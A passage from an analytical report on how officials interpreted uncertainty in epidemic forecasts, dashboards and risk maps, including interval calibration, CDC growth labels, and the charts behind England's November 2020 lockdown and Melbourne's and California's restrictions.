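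Iceland's small population makes such judgements harder. The official compared the country's daily figures to a sawtooth. When admissions average four a day, chance alone produces anything from one to eight on most days, so an overnight doubling is little evidence of a real rise.

### Why officials distrusted modelled malaria maps

Officials can also reject a display because they doubt the data behind it. For *How useful are malaria risk maps at the country level?* (2020), Ghilardi, Okello and colleagues interviewed 64 people in 2017 and 2018, including 14 in Kenya, 17 in Malawi and 27 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Eighteen were government officers, 37 worked for donors, United Nations agencies or non-governmental organisations, and nine were researchers.

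Kenya, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo all had maps from a statistical model that used surveys of malaria infection to estimate the infection rate in places nobody had surveyed. Only Kenya used this kind of map in its national malaria strategy. Malawi mapped cases recorded by its health system, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mapped household survey results by province.

Officials in Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo thought the modelled maps relied on too few surveys. They also could not tell which data had gone into the model and did not feel sufficiently involved in making the maps. Their concern about the number of surveys is a sound judgement about uncertainty, because an estimate for a district far from any survey can be very imprecise.

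Routine health records have gaps too, but officials knew what the gaps were and could allow for them. One Congolese official considered the records inaccurate but good enough to show which areas were worse affected. This is reasonable if the errors are similar everywhere, but if remote areas report a smaller share of their cases, the map will make them look safer than they are.

Officials also preferred maps that showed what they expected. In Malawi, the modelled map showed no change in the infection rate between 2000 and 2010. Another evaluation had concluded that malaria programmes reduced child deaths over that period, and the country had won an award for its progress. Ghilardi and colleagues point out that the two studies were not comparable because they used different data and indicators. Both could be right, for example if better treatment prevented deaths without making infection less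 common. Officials with good evidence of progress should give little weight to an imprecise map, but they should apply the same standard to an imprecise map that shows success.

In Kenya, researchers had worked with the malaria programme for more than 20 years, and officials had helped choose the data for the maps. The officials trusted the maps and used them to explain to some counties why they would not receive mosquito nets. They also compared maps from different years to follow progress, and one official described the map as getting lighter and lighter. Such comparisons are risky near the boundary between two colours. The Kenyan strategy used one colour for infection rates of 10% to 20% and another for 20% to 40%, so an area whose estimate fell from 21% to 19% would change colour even if the margin of error was several points.

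Officials had another reason besides distrust to leave the modelled maps aside. Malaria was common almost everywhere in Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and both countries distributed nets nationwide, so a better map would not have changed that decision. The interviews were part of an evaluation of the projects that had supported the maps, so some interviewees may have softened their criticism. Ghilardi and colleagues do not report how officials would have responded to a map that marked its least certain districts.

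### Do people understand the charts they like?

The most common advice in Hadley and colleagues' interviews was to keep charts simple, which nearly everyone offered unprompted. The COVID-19 Multi-Model Comparison Collaboration had received much the same advice in 2020. In its online survey, 95% of respondents found graphs very helpful. They disagreed more about particular designs. One graph was clear to 88% and easy to interpret for 80%, compared with 54% and 35% for another. Respondents gave lower ratings to charts that combined bars, lines and shading.

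These percentages combine answers from decision-makers from low- and middle-income countries, modellers, researchers and international funders, according to *Recalibrating the notion of modelling for policymaking during pandemics* (Teerawattananon, KC and colleagues, 2022). The collaboration recruited respondents through its own networks, and the guidance acknowledges that they were not a representative sample.

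Respondents complained that some charts left out uncertainty and that others had bands without an explanation. The collaboration's advice only partly solves this problem, because it lets modellers use error bars for the standard deviation, the standard error or a confidence interval, and readers can't tell these apart without a label.

A high rating for clarity is also weak evidence of understanding. In the influenza experiment of October 2020, participants' confidence was almost unrelated to how many questions they answered correctly. Interviews have the same weakness, because they can only uncover misunderstandings that someone noticed. For example, an official who mistook the top of a band for the expected number and never found out would remember the chart as clear.

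Experiments support the call for simplicity if it means removing clutter, but not if it means removing the uncertainty. Many lay readers could not count the lines on a chart with 15 forecasts, while readers who saw only an average line became far too sure of what would happen. An official who asks for a simpler chart may want either change, so the modeller should find out which before deleting the uncertainty band.

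Interviews can reveal problems that a short experiment with online participants would miss, such as a chart losing credibility because a curve runs off the page. Interviewees also wanted the same colours and layout every week, so that officials could get used to a chart and ask for changes. An unfamiliar design that does badly in a single test might do better after a month of briefings.

But these accounts depend on memory, often several years after the event, and a modeller may remember a chart as successful because the government took the advice. They also include few politicians. Only four of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees held senior government posts, a category that could include agency heads and chief scientific advisers as well as cabinet members. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* acknowledges that its findings may not reflect politicians' views.

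Hadley, Holliman and colleagues propose an experiment to measure separately whether public health decision-makers like a chart and whether they understand it. Participants would see pairs of charts that differ in one feature, say which they found easier, and write down what they had learned as if briefing a colleague. Researchers would then score the text for accuracy and completeness. To test how well the text conveys the information, they could also give it to a second official who had not seen the chart and ask for the probability that the hospitals would run out of beds.

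## What forecast reports and dashboards showed

Many of the charts that officials could consult during COVID-19 still exist, so studying them doesn't depend on memory, as interviews do. Researchers have counted how many of these charts showed uncertainty, and forecasters have checked how often outcomes fell inside the forecasts' uncertainty bands.

### Case counts without error bars

A dashboard is a web page that brings together regularly updated charts, maps and tables. *Uncertainty displays in pandemic dashboards* (Tessema, Shahezian and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 public COVID-19 dashboards in Canada, nearly all from governments, universities or publicly funded health organisations. Only one had a chart that showed uncertainty. Text on 29 mentioned uncertainty, most often because of reporting delays, but none explained how to take it into account. One had a warning that a list might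 not reflect everyone's tests and a request that readers keep that in mind. An official can't tell from such a warning whether the count is 2% or 40% too low.

The researchers who coded the dashboards agreed poorly on the most important items. Tessema and colleagues compared two people's answers for 33 dashboards using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.38 over all items, but only 0.07 over the seven central ones, such as the dashboard's audience and whether it reported any uncertainty. A third reviewer helped settle the disagreements.

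A low kappa is less worrying for rare features, because coders who almost always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Suppose two coders each found a chart with uncertainty on one of the 33 dashboards, but not the same one. They would agree on 31 dashboards, or 94%, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. The finding of one dashboard in 69 is therefore fairly safe. The count of 29 is less certain, because mentions of uncertainty were common enough for reliable coders to reach a high kappa, and the average kappa does not show whether they did.

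The researchers used ChatGPT to extract data from another 30 dashboards, then checked the results by hand. The software may not have loaded all the interactive charts, so they could have missed some error bars. They also had no access to internal dashboards, where officials may have seen more error bars. Only two of the public dashboards had health professionals as their stated audience, and 51 had no stated audience.

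### Why forecasts more often had a band

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations*, found that forecasts showed uncertainty far more often. They analysed 668 English-language charts and graphics for the public from January to July 2020, mostly American and mostly from news media. Of the 57 that forecast the epidemic or estimated how fast it was spreading, 48 (84%) showed uncertainty. Of these, 29 used intervals, 14 compared models or scenarios, and five had only a written statement.

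The 84% is a generous count because it includes comparisons of scenarios, which do not show how wrong a forecast may be. Only about half of the 57 charts had an interval, and four showed intervals at more than one level.

The contrast with Canada is mainly between forecasts and counts, since only one of the 69 dashboards made forecasts. A forecasting model usually produces a range of possible outcomes, so drawing a band takes little extra work. But a case count is a single number, and an agency must estimate how many reports are still missing before it can draw a band around it. Tessema and colleagues also suggest that common dashboard software makes advanced displays hard to build, but that would explain a lack of dotplots better than a lack of error bars.

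A recent count shown without an uncertainty band can be seriously misleading. *Detection of Real-Time Changes in Direction of COVID-19 Transmission* (Richard, Susswein and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from New Mexico. On 10 May 2024, the state had reports of 99 emergency department visits for COVID-19 in the previous seven days, about a quarter fewer than the 130 for the seven days before 3 May. But 30% of the reports for the latest week had not yet arrived, and the final count was 141. An estimate of the final count, with a band around it, could have warned readers that visits might be rising.

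On 7 April 2020, the University of Washington's COVID-19 forecast site showed shaded uncertainty bands around its projections. By 11 September, the shading was off by default. Zhang and colleagues do not report why. Many people never change default settings, so they would have seen only the projection line.

### Weekly reports to the Australian government

Australian modellers kept an unusually full record of what they sent to officials. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, they wrote 152 weekly situation reports for national and state governments and public health committees. The main display was a chart of daily case forecasts with credible intervals. The published versions shade six intervals, including the 60% interval. Its upper edge is the 80th percentile, the value needed for the ward decision described earlier.

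The modellers changed the charts as they learned how recipients used them. Besides the sampled curves that kept readers from misreading the edges of the band, they added plots of the probability of each peak date and height. The complete simulated curves also let them calculate the chance of meeting a target based on a 14-day average, as they did for Victoria in 2020.

They lacked the capacity to formally test how readers understood the reports, so they relied on regular contact with officials, and several of them sat on key public health committees. Like the interviews, this contact could reveal only the misunderstandings that someone noticed.

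The reports also plotted the previous week's forecast against the new data, to help officials judge how far to trust the current one. This is useful, but a good record can lead officials to trust later forecasts too much. During the Delta wave of 2021, the 50% intervals contained almost exactly half of the outcomes. When the first Omicron wave arrived, the forecasts were overconfident, at first too low and then too high.

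Some of the advice was still useful when the numbers were wrong. In January 2022, the forecasts put the Omicron peaks about two weeks too late but correctly predicted that cases would start to fall within weeks. This mattered to governments because staff absences were disrupting food supplies. In June 2022, the modellers added genetic data on a new variant and forecast a rise while reported cases were still falling. Cases rose later that month. The modellers could explain to officials why the forecast had turned upwards, which the band alone could not have shown.

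### How often outcomes fell inside the bands

American forecasters were more overconfident. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. Only one team's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographical level, and that team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36%.

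Coverage was worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead, and it also depended on the phase of the epidemic. For nearly all teams, it was highest when cases were at a low point. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed forecasts, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. In November 2020, the combined forecast for states and territories had coverage below 50% even one week ahead.

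Lopez and colleagues also checked whether forecasts predicted the right direction. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks when cases were peaking, and less common for weeks when cases were growing. Forecasters tended to recognise a surge late and then expect it to continue. An official who waited for a confident forecast of growth before preparing extra beds would often have prepared them too late.

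These repeated failures led CDC to stop posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% intervals for most locations at every horizon. Stopping was reasonable because many readers would have trusted the intervals. CDC could have widened them instead, but intervals wide enough to cover a surge might have been of little use to officials in quieter periods. Forecasts of deaths were more reliable, partly because forecasters could use reported cases as an early sign of later deaths.

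Influenza forecasts have done better, though their 95% intervals are still too narrow. The next table gives the coverage of CDC's combined forecast of weekly hospital admissions, from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

| Season | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| 2022–23 | 86% | 82% | 79% | 78% |

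The intervals performed much worse than these averages in some weeks. In the second season, admissions rose steeply in October and November 2022. In the worst week for each, only 29% of outcomes fell inside the one-week intervals and 15% inside the four-week intervals. An official who knew only the season's average would have trusted the forecasts far too much during the surge.

Coverage has since improved. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza hospital admissions* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures for the method CDC used in each season.

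| Season | 50% intervals, national | 95% intervals, national | 50% intervals, states | 95% intervals, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 58% | 81% | 46% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 44% | 91% | 51% | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 70% | 92% | 61% | 91% |

In 2024–25, the inner band of the national forecast was too wide and the outer band was too narrow. Outcomes near the middle of the forecast and extreme outcomes were both more common than the chart implied. Widening or narrowing both bands would correct one error and worsen the other.

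The way an agency combines models also affects coverage. Taking the median of the models' percentiles, as CDC does, tends to give narrower intervals than a linear pool, which mixes the models' full distributions. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares the two methods on state influenza forecasts over two seasons. The 95% intervals from the pool contained 96% of outcomes, and those from the median contained 81%. Both charts would label their intervals "95%", so a reader could not tell from the label that their coverage differed.

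Frutos and colleagues tried giving more weight to models that had recently done well. This often improved coverage, but no version was consistently best, and they concluded that the unweighted median may be preferable for now. They did not test the linear pool.

### When a correct reading leads to the wrong decision

A reader who understands a forecast interval perfectly will still get the probabilities wrong if the interval is badly calibrated. The hospital's one-week forecast has a 95% interval from 27 to 59 admissions. If capacity is 59, someone who reads the chart correctly will put the chance of exceeding it at 2.5%. The surge ward is worth opening only if that chance is above 20%, so the hospital will keep it closed.

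Suppose that only half of the outcomes fall inside such intervals, as happened with COVID-19 cases during surges. If the misses are split evenly above and below the interval, the chance of exceeding capacity is 25%. If nearly all of them are above it, which is more likely when forecasters underestimate growth, the chance is close to 50%. Keeping the ward closed then has an expected loss of 1.25 to 2.5, compared with a cost of 1 for opening it.

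Officials can partly correct for poor coverage if they know about it. For a bell-shaped forecast, a "95%" band that contains 80% of outcomes should be about 1.5 times as wide as it is, and one that contains 50% should be nearly three times as wide. But coverage varies with the phase of the epidemic, so a correction based on the season's average will be too small in a surge and too large in a quiet period. Agencies could help by publishing, next to the current forecast, a separate figure for past coverage during periods of growth.

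This also affects how to interpret the experiments on reading charts. In the task with blankets for alpacas, for example, participants lost points for being more cautious than the displayed probabilities justified. In a real surge, some extra caution would have been sensible, because the true probabilities were higher than the displayed ones. But officials would need to know the direction of the error, since the same forecasts tended to be too high around the peak.

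### Labels in place of intervals

Agencies can avoid some reading errors by turning an interval into a word. CDC does this with its estimates of the reproduction number, R, which is above 1 when infections are growing. CDC's model gives a distribution of possible values for R, and the share above 1 is the probability that infections are growing.

The cut-offs in the table come from CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*. The examples are COVID-19 estimates for late April 2024 from CDC's *Current Epidemic Growth Status (Based on Rt) for States and Territories* (2024).

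| Probability that R is above 1 | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Growing | none |
| 75–90% | Likely growing | Texas, 78% |
| 25–75% | Not changing | Florida, 69% |
| 10–25% | Likely declining | New York, 12% |
| Below 10% | Declining | Indiana, 4% |

The labels suit the way forecasts reach policymakers. *Communicating About Disease Forecasting*, a guide from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), notes that contact with policymakers often goes through staff with limited time or knowledge, and recommends concise briefs. A staff member can pass on "likely growing" without explaining what a credible interval is. In the same guide, Utah's health department advises against disregarding uncertainty and against showing models with conflicting results. This advice is hard to follow in full, because disagreement between models is part of the uncertainty.

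Unlike raw counts, the labels also correct for late reports. In New Mexico on 10 May 2024, CDC's label was "growing" when the incomplete count suggested a fall. The national label was also "growing" that week, when COVID-19 accounted for only 0.3% of emergency visits. That share reached 1.0% by 5 July and peaked at 2.6% in late August.

The labels were less useful at the end of the wave. Richard and colleagues found that the labels gave no early sign of the decline in New Mexico, although they did later confirm that the fall in visits was not caused by missing reports. The evaluation covers a single summer and does not count how often a "growing" label was wrong, which is difficult to do because nobody can observe R directly. An earlier version of CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that the agency therefore tests its method on simulated epidemics, where it knows the true value, and checks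 that the estimates fit the real data.

### What the labels leave out

The middle label, "not changing", can mean that infections are level or that the data are too weak to show whether they are rising or falling. CDC's name for this category in early May 2024, "stable or uncertain", included the second possibility, but the current name leaves it out. The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, November 18* (2025) quotes CDC's map text for that month, which described the epidemic as "not changing" and gave a 56.23% probability that it was growing. That probability is close to even, so it is not evidence that infections were level.

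CDC's labels can hide large differences in uncertainty. Before CDC introduced them, New Mexico Department of Health's *COVID 19 Epidemiologic Update* (2021) gave R as 1.0 for both the whole state and its northwest, but the 95% interval was 0.8 to 1.2 for the state and 0.3 to 1.9 for the northwest. At 0.3, each generation of infections would be 70% smaller than the last, and at 1.9 it would be almost twice as large. Under CDC's current rule, both places would be labeled "not changing". An official who saw only that label might think the situation in the northwest was stable, whereas the interval would show that better data were needed there.

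The ambiguity also makes it hard to compare labels. On 18 October 2024, the national label was "not changing", although 37 of the 48 states and districts with an estimate were "declining" or "likely declining" and none was growing. Perhaps the national estimate was too uncertain to show a direction. At the time, CDC estimated R for each state independently. According to the current version of CDC's *Behind the Model*, a new model introduced in June 2026 builds state estimates from local ones, which should make such conflicts less common.

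The new model also gives estimates for local areas around hospitals and, like the model behind the Australian cancer atlas, smooths them using data from other areas. Smoothing makes the labels more stable, but a local official may take "growing" as evidence from local hospitals when the data come largely from a neighbouring city. CDC gives no estimate for areas with too few visits or unreliable data, which is clearer than a misleading label.

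Another problem is that the label depends on how sure CDC is that infections are growing, not how fast. If R is 1.02 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.04, the probability of growth is about 97%, and the label is "growing". If R is 1.3 with an interval from 0.8 to 1.8, the probability is 88%, and the label is only "likely growing", even though the second epidemic is probably much more urgent. The UK Health Security Agency avoids this problem by counting only a rise of at least 20% over two weeks as an increase.

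The labels also do not show how much disease there is, and CDC tells readers to use them with other measures. ACCIDDA's *CDC Epidemic Trends and Rt snapshots for AZ, CO, NM, and UT* (2026) does this in its summary, which gives the COVID-19 trend in Colorado as "likely growing" and adds that COVID-19's share of emergency visits was very low. A minister who saw only the label might prepare for a surge that was still far off.

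People can drop qualifying words when they pass on an estimate. Becker's Hospital Review's *COVID cases rising in most states* reported that infections were "increasing or likely increasing" in 45 states, but its headline left out "likely". Under CDC's cut-offs, a state can be labelled "likely growing" with up to a 25% chance that infections there are not growing.

Fixed cut-offs also may not match the decision. In April 2024, Florida (69%) and Texas (78%) had different labels, though few decisions would depend on that difference. An official who prepares once the probability of growth reaches 20%, as in the ward example, should prepare in every place labelled "not changing" and in some labelled "likely declining". That official needs the probability itself, which CDC has published alongside the labels.

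An agency can keep the simplicity of categories by giving a probability for each one. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* includes a forecast of influenza admissions in Massachusetts, made in December 2022 for the following week. The combined forecast gave an 82% chance that the admission rate would be "very high", 15% that it would be "high" and 2% that it would be "moderate". A hospital manager could compare these probabilities with the threshold for opening a ward if the categories matched the hospital's capacity and the forecast was well calibrated.

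## Decisions in which an uncertainty display played a part

### England's second lockdown

On 31 October 2020, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second national lockdown in England at a televised press conference. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, presented charts of the epidemic there. The charts are available in a corrected version, *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020). MPs voted for the lockdown on 4 November, and it began the next day.

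One slide compared three estimates of daily new infections in late October. The REACT-1 study gave 86,300 to 105,800, the Office for National Statistics gave 38,500 to 79,200, and SPI-M, the committee of epidemic modellers that advised the government, gave 50,000 to 63,000. The REACT-1 range lies entirely above the other two, so at least one of the three ranges almost certainly left out a large source of error.

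Another slide caused most of the later argument. It showed four curves of daily deaths over the winter, each from a different modelling group and none with uncertainty bands. The highest peaked at more than 4,000. A label in capitals described them as scenarios, not predictions or forecasts. Vallance told MPs three days later, in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020), that the groups were helping to prepare a new "reasonable worst-case scenario" for government planning. They had assumed a reproduction number of 1.3 to 1.5, which might rise by 10% in winter. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson added, in the Science Media Centre's *Expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, that the scenarios were meant to be pessimistic and assumed that England's tiered regional restrictions would have little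 effect.

In the next table, the peaks of the three lower curves come from Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?*. Howdon and Heneghan (2020) used software to read the figures for 1 November off the chart, and reported them in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*.

| Modelling group | Peak daily deaths | Daily deaths on 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | over 4,000 | 1,000 |
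| Imperial College London | 2,700 | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 2,000 | 266 |
| Warwick | 1,900 | 234 |
| Recorded deaths | – | just over 200 |

The highest curve was already nearly five times too high when Vallance showed it. The tiered restrictions that began in mid-October explain little of the gap, because most people who died around 1 November had caught the virus weeks earlier. The group had lowered its estimate by then, according to BBC News in *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown*, but Vallance showed the old version at the press conference.

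Still, a peak of 4,000 deaths a day was not absurd if growth went unchecked. BBC News' *Covid: Johnson says Covid statistics 'irrefutable' amid new row* reported that deaths were doubling every fortnight. At that rate, 200 deaths a day would become 4,000 in about 60 days, at the end of December. But growth was slowing, and if deaths doubled every three weeks, they would reach 4,000 a day at the end of January.

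Even close readers disagreed about what the slide showed, so at least one of them misread it. Andrew Griffith, an MP on the committee, told Vallance that the highest peak was almost double the next one and that the other three were within about 20% of each other. By Reaction's figures, the highest peak was about one and a half times the next, and the other three differed by up to 40%.

### A one-in-four figure reported as the worst case

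Vallance told MPs to concentrate on two other charts, SPI-M's six-week projections of hospital admissions and deaths. The government later found that the shaded bands on these charts were too high. The correction lowered the upper edge for 8 December from about 1,500 deaths a day to 1,010, and the upper edge for admissions from 9,000 to 6,200, but did not change the central lines. The press reported it on 6 November, two days after MPs had voted.

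According to the government's correction note, the error was in the interquartile ranges, which are 50% bands. If the projection was well calibrated, deaths had a one-in-four chance of exceeding the upper edge of the band. News reports called that edge a worst case. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*, for example, gave the new "worst-case scenario" as 1,010 deaths a day. Readers who took 1,010 as the limit would have been far too confident that deaths would stay below it.

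The government said that the error did not affect the insights from the charts. This is true of the direction of the epidemic, but the error did change some probabilities that a reader might need. Daily deaths had peaked at 1,073 in the first wave, according to ITV News' *Covid* (2020). On the original chart, the top of the 50% band was well above that level, so the chance of exceeding the first-wave peak on 8 December was more than 25%. On the corrected chart it was less than 25%. An official who would lock down only if that chance exceeded 25% should have chosen a lockdown on the original chart but not on the corrected one. The correction made little difference to the argument about hospitals, because Vallance expected admissions to pass the first-wave peak by about the end of November.

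Another slide, from the National Health Service (NHS), projected that COVID-19 patients' demand for beds would pass the first-wave peak on about 20 November, the beds then available on about 23 November, and all surge capacity on about 4 December. The chart had a 50% band, but the dates had no range. Small errors in the growth rate shift such dates substantially. If demand doubles every 17 days and reaches a certain level in 20 days, it would take 29 days to reach the same level if it doubled every 25 days. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told MPs that it was almost impossible to give exact dates.

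In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, the Office for Statistics Regulation complained that the government had published the sources for the slides three days late. The government had also not shared the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case, which Johnson had mentioned at the press conference. Without these, nobody outside government could tell how pessimistic the 4,000 figure was. Lord Bethell, a health minister, accepted the criticism in the House of Lords but blamed the speed of the press conference (Parallel Parliament, *Covid-19*, 2020).

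### How ministers read the charts

The most detailed evidence on ministers comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which took testimony from politicians, officials and scientists. Its chair, Hallett (2025), concluded in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios. Whitty testified that people often interpreted the scenarios as predictions, although the scientists had not presented them that way. Hallett gives the example of autumn 2020, when the government used draft worst-case scenarios in its public case for the lockdown.

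A minister who is considering a lockdown needs to know what would happen without one, so using a scenario in this way can be reasonable. But it is a mistake to treat a deliberately pessimistic scenario as the expected result of doing nothing. The slide made this mistake easy to make because it did not show how likely any of the curves were.

Vallance testified that it was "hard work" to make sure that Johnson had understood a particular graph. In his evening notes from 2020, he described Johnson as "bamboozled" after a meeting about schools, and as struggling with doubling times and with the difference between relative and absolute risk. None of the notes that Hallett quotes is about a shaded band or an interval. The notes suggest that Johnson found quantitative material difficult, but they do not show how he read the uncertainty in a projection.

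Vallance said he did not think Johnson was uniquely unable to grasp these concepts, and Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. Johnson told the Inquiry that Vallance and Whitty had presented the science in the way most useful to politicians. On 20 September 2020 he also met scientists who disagreed with the official advice, including Carl Heneghan, who later criticised the slides.

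On 6 November, Johnson defended the lockdown with a sound argument based on observed data rather than the scenarios. He said that hospital admissions had risen by 25% in a week, which implies a doubling time of about three weeks.

The advisers could have made the uncertainty clearer. SAGE, the committee that gave the government scientific advice in emergencies, only occasionally recorded in its minutes how confident its members were in a conclusion, and Whitty told the Inquiry that it should have done so more thoroughly from the start. SAGE also gave ministers a single agreed view. Whitty's deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, defended this, saying that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to follow. The winter scenarios instead showed four groups' curves separately, and the public mostly remembered the highest. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, found it confusing that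 one slide showed deaths at two to four times their first-wave peak while the next showed admissions only about 25% above theirs. Vallance replied that the two slides covered different periods.

### Other reasons for the lockdown

BBC News reported, without naming a source, that Vallance and Whitty had used the graph with the 4,000 peak in the meetings where the government decided on the lockdown. Their use of the graph does not show that it changed anyone's mind.

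Whitty, however, told MPs that much of his own advice rested on what had already happened. He cited the number of COVID-19 patients in English hospitals, which rose from 536 on 7 September to more than 2,500 by early October and more than 10,000 on 3 November. The last two figures imply a doubling time of about 16 days. The Office for National Statistics reported that infections were still rising too. It estimated that 1.13% of people in England would have tested positive between 10 and 23 October, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of 1.07% to 1.19%. An official could have supported a lockdown based on these figures without seeing a projection.

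Whether the projections mattered depends on what would have justified a lockdown. Whitty thought a return to the April peak was realistic and serious enough to justify one, so it made little difference to him whether deaths would reach 1,000 or 4,000 a day. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, disagreed because the NHS had coped with the first peak, so ministers would have more options at 1,000 deaths a day than at 4,000. Both positions are consistent with a correct reading of the slides.

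The events of September are further evidence that an alarming chart was not enough. On 21 September Vallance and Whitty publicly presented a scenario in which cases doubled until they reached about 50,000 a day and deaths later reached 200 a day. The government did not impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A Treasury briefing had called one "catastrophic" for the economy and advised the chancellor to oppose it, but Hallett found that the briefing did not analyse the economic cost of not having one. Hallett also found that Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions in September and October, as The Independent reported. By the end of October the hospitals were much fuller, which may have persuaded him more than another chart did.

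### What Melbourne's forecasts showed before its lockdown

In Melbourne, the dates of forecasts and restrictions help show which charts could have influenced which decisions. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* (Moss, Price and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the models behind the weekly reports to Australian governments. In May 2020, Melbourne's state, Victoria, had fewer than six local cases a day, and the model's forecasts did not include a large outbreak. By late June there were more than 60 cases a day.

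| Forecast | 50% credible band | 95% credible band |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | flat | includes a large outbreak |
| 1 July | includes growth; top edge close to later counts | from zero to over 1,000 cases a day |
| 8 July | narrow and falling | below later counts |
| 15 July | contains all later counts | from zero to over 1,000 cases a day |

On 24 June the upper edge of the 95% band rose, so the model gave at least a 2.5% chance of growth. The 50% band stayed flat, so the chance of a large outbreak was below about 25%. An official who would impose early restrictions at a chance of, say, 10% could not tell from the bands whether the chance had reached that level. An official who looked only at the 50% band would have seen no outbreak.

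A week later, the median forecast exceeded 100 cases a day. Actual cases followed the top of the 50% band, so a hospital that planned for the median would still have prepared for too few patients.

The Victorian government announced stay-at-home orders for ten Melbourne postcodes on 30 June, a day before the modellers produced the 1 July forecast. Officials may have been responding to the 24 June forecast, but the growing number of cases and the known clusters explain the decision at least as well.

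Moss and colleagues date the lockdown of the whole city to 7 July, six days after the forecast that a large outbreak was likely. The timing is consistent with the forecast having contributed to the decision, but Moss and colleagues do not report what the decision-makers concluded from it. The decision-makers may not have seen these bands, because the weekly reports combined this model with others.

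If the government had postponed the lockdown to see the forecast of 8 July, a correct reading of the chart would have encouraged it to wait longer. Reported cases seemed to have fallen between 25 and 30 June, and the model projected a further fall, even after its usual correction for late reports. But reporting had become slower, perhaps because laboratories and contact tracers were overwhelmed. The uncertainty band was narrow because the model did not allow for this extra delay.

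The later bands were instead too wide, at least for anyone who wanted a usable range. About two weeks ahead, the 95% bands already ran from zero to more than 1,000 cases a day. In the forecast of 22 July, the upper edge eventually reached 45,000. Cases peaked at about 450 a day by the end of that month. The bands were this wide partly because nobody knew how well the restrictions would work.

### Rules that replace the chart

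A government can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which number will trigger a change in policy. In early September 2020 the Victorian government announced that it would ease restrictions in steps if the 14-day average of new cases fell below set thresholds. The modellers could then calculate the probability of reaching each threshold by a given date.

| Average daily cases | Date reached | Date of forecast | Forecast chance of reaching it by that date |
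|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 13 September | 26 August | 64% |
| 25 or fewer | 22 September | 26 August | 64% |
| 10 or fewer | 9 October | 23 September | 68% |
| 5 or fewer | 21 October | 23 September | 73% |

Moss and colleagues point out that, two to four weeks ahead, the forecasts gave each threshold a better than even chance of being reached by the date it was. A better test is whether those chances average 50%, because events should come before a well-calibrated forecaster's median date half the time and after it half the time. All four figures in the table are above 50%, so each threshold was reached somewhat later than the median forecast. Four overlapping forecasts are too few to show that the model was generally too optimistic, and an earlier forecast for the ten-case threshold gave only a 23% chance.

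California went further and tied restrictions to hospital capacity, so nobody had to interpret a fan chart to know whether the restrictions applied. Its regional order of December 2020 required people to stay at home once less than 15% of their region's intensive-care capacity was available. The restrictions lasted at least three weeks and ended when a four-week projection put availability at 15% or more.

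Such a rule does not remove the uncertainty, however. Suppose a model projects that 16% of intensive-care beds will be free in each of two regions, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in one and 12 in the other. The rule would lift restrictions in both. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, the chance that no beds will be free is almost zero in the first region but about 9% in the second. Treating the two regions alike is variance neglect, although the threshold may have been set at 15% rather than zero to leave a margin for error.

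California could have written the uncertainty into the rule, for example by lifting restrictions only when the chance of running out of beds was below 5%. That would have kept the second region closed. It would also have required a model with accurate probabilities, and American forecasts had poor coverage during the winter surge. A fixed margin is cruder, but it is easier to explain and depends less on the model's estimate of its error.

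The Californian rule is firmer evidence of a model's influence than the English slides, because the projection formally determined when a region could reopen. But it does not show that the model led the state to adopt the rule. In the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation's *CORI Community of Practice Summer Series (Part 2)* (2026), a state official credits modelling of intensive-care capacity with driving the order. According to the same presentation, models are usually one piece of evidence among many, and it can be impossible to prove that a decision would have been different without one. California might have imposed similar restrictions anyway because its hospitals were filling up.

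### Testimony and hindsight

Infections in England may have stopped growing before the lockdown began. The Department of Health and Social Care's *REACT-1 study of coronavirus transmission* gives a reproduction number of 1.56 for 16 to 25 October but 0.85 for 26 October to 2 November. The Office for National Statistics also thought new infections had levelled off at about 50,000 a day. These results make it harder to say how many people would have died without the lockdown. They do not show that ministers misread the slides, because nobody had the full results on 31 October.

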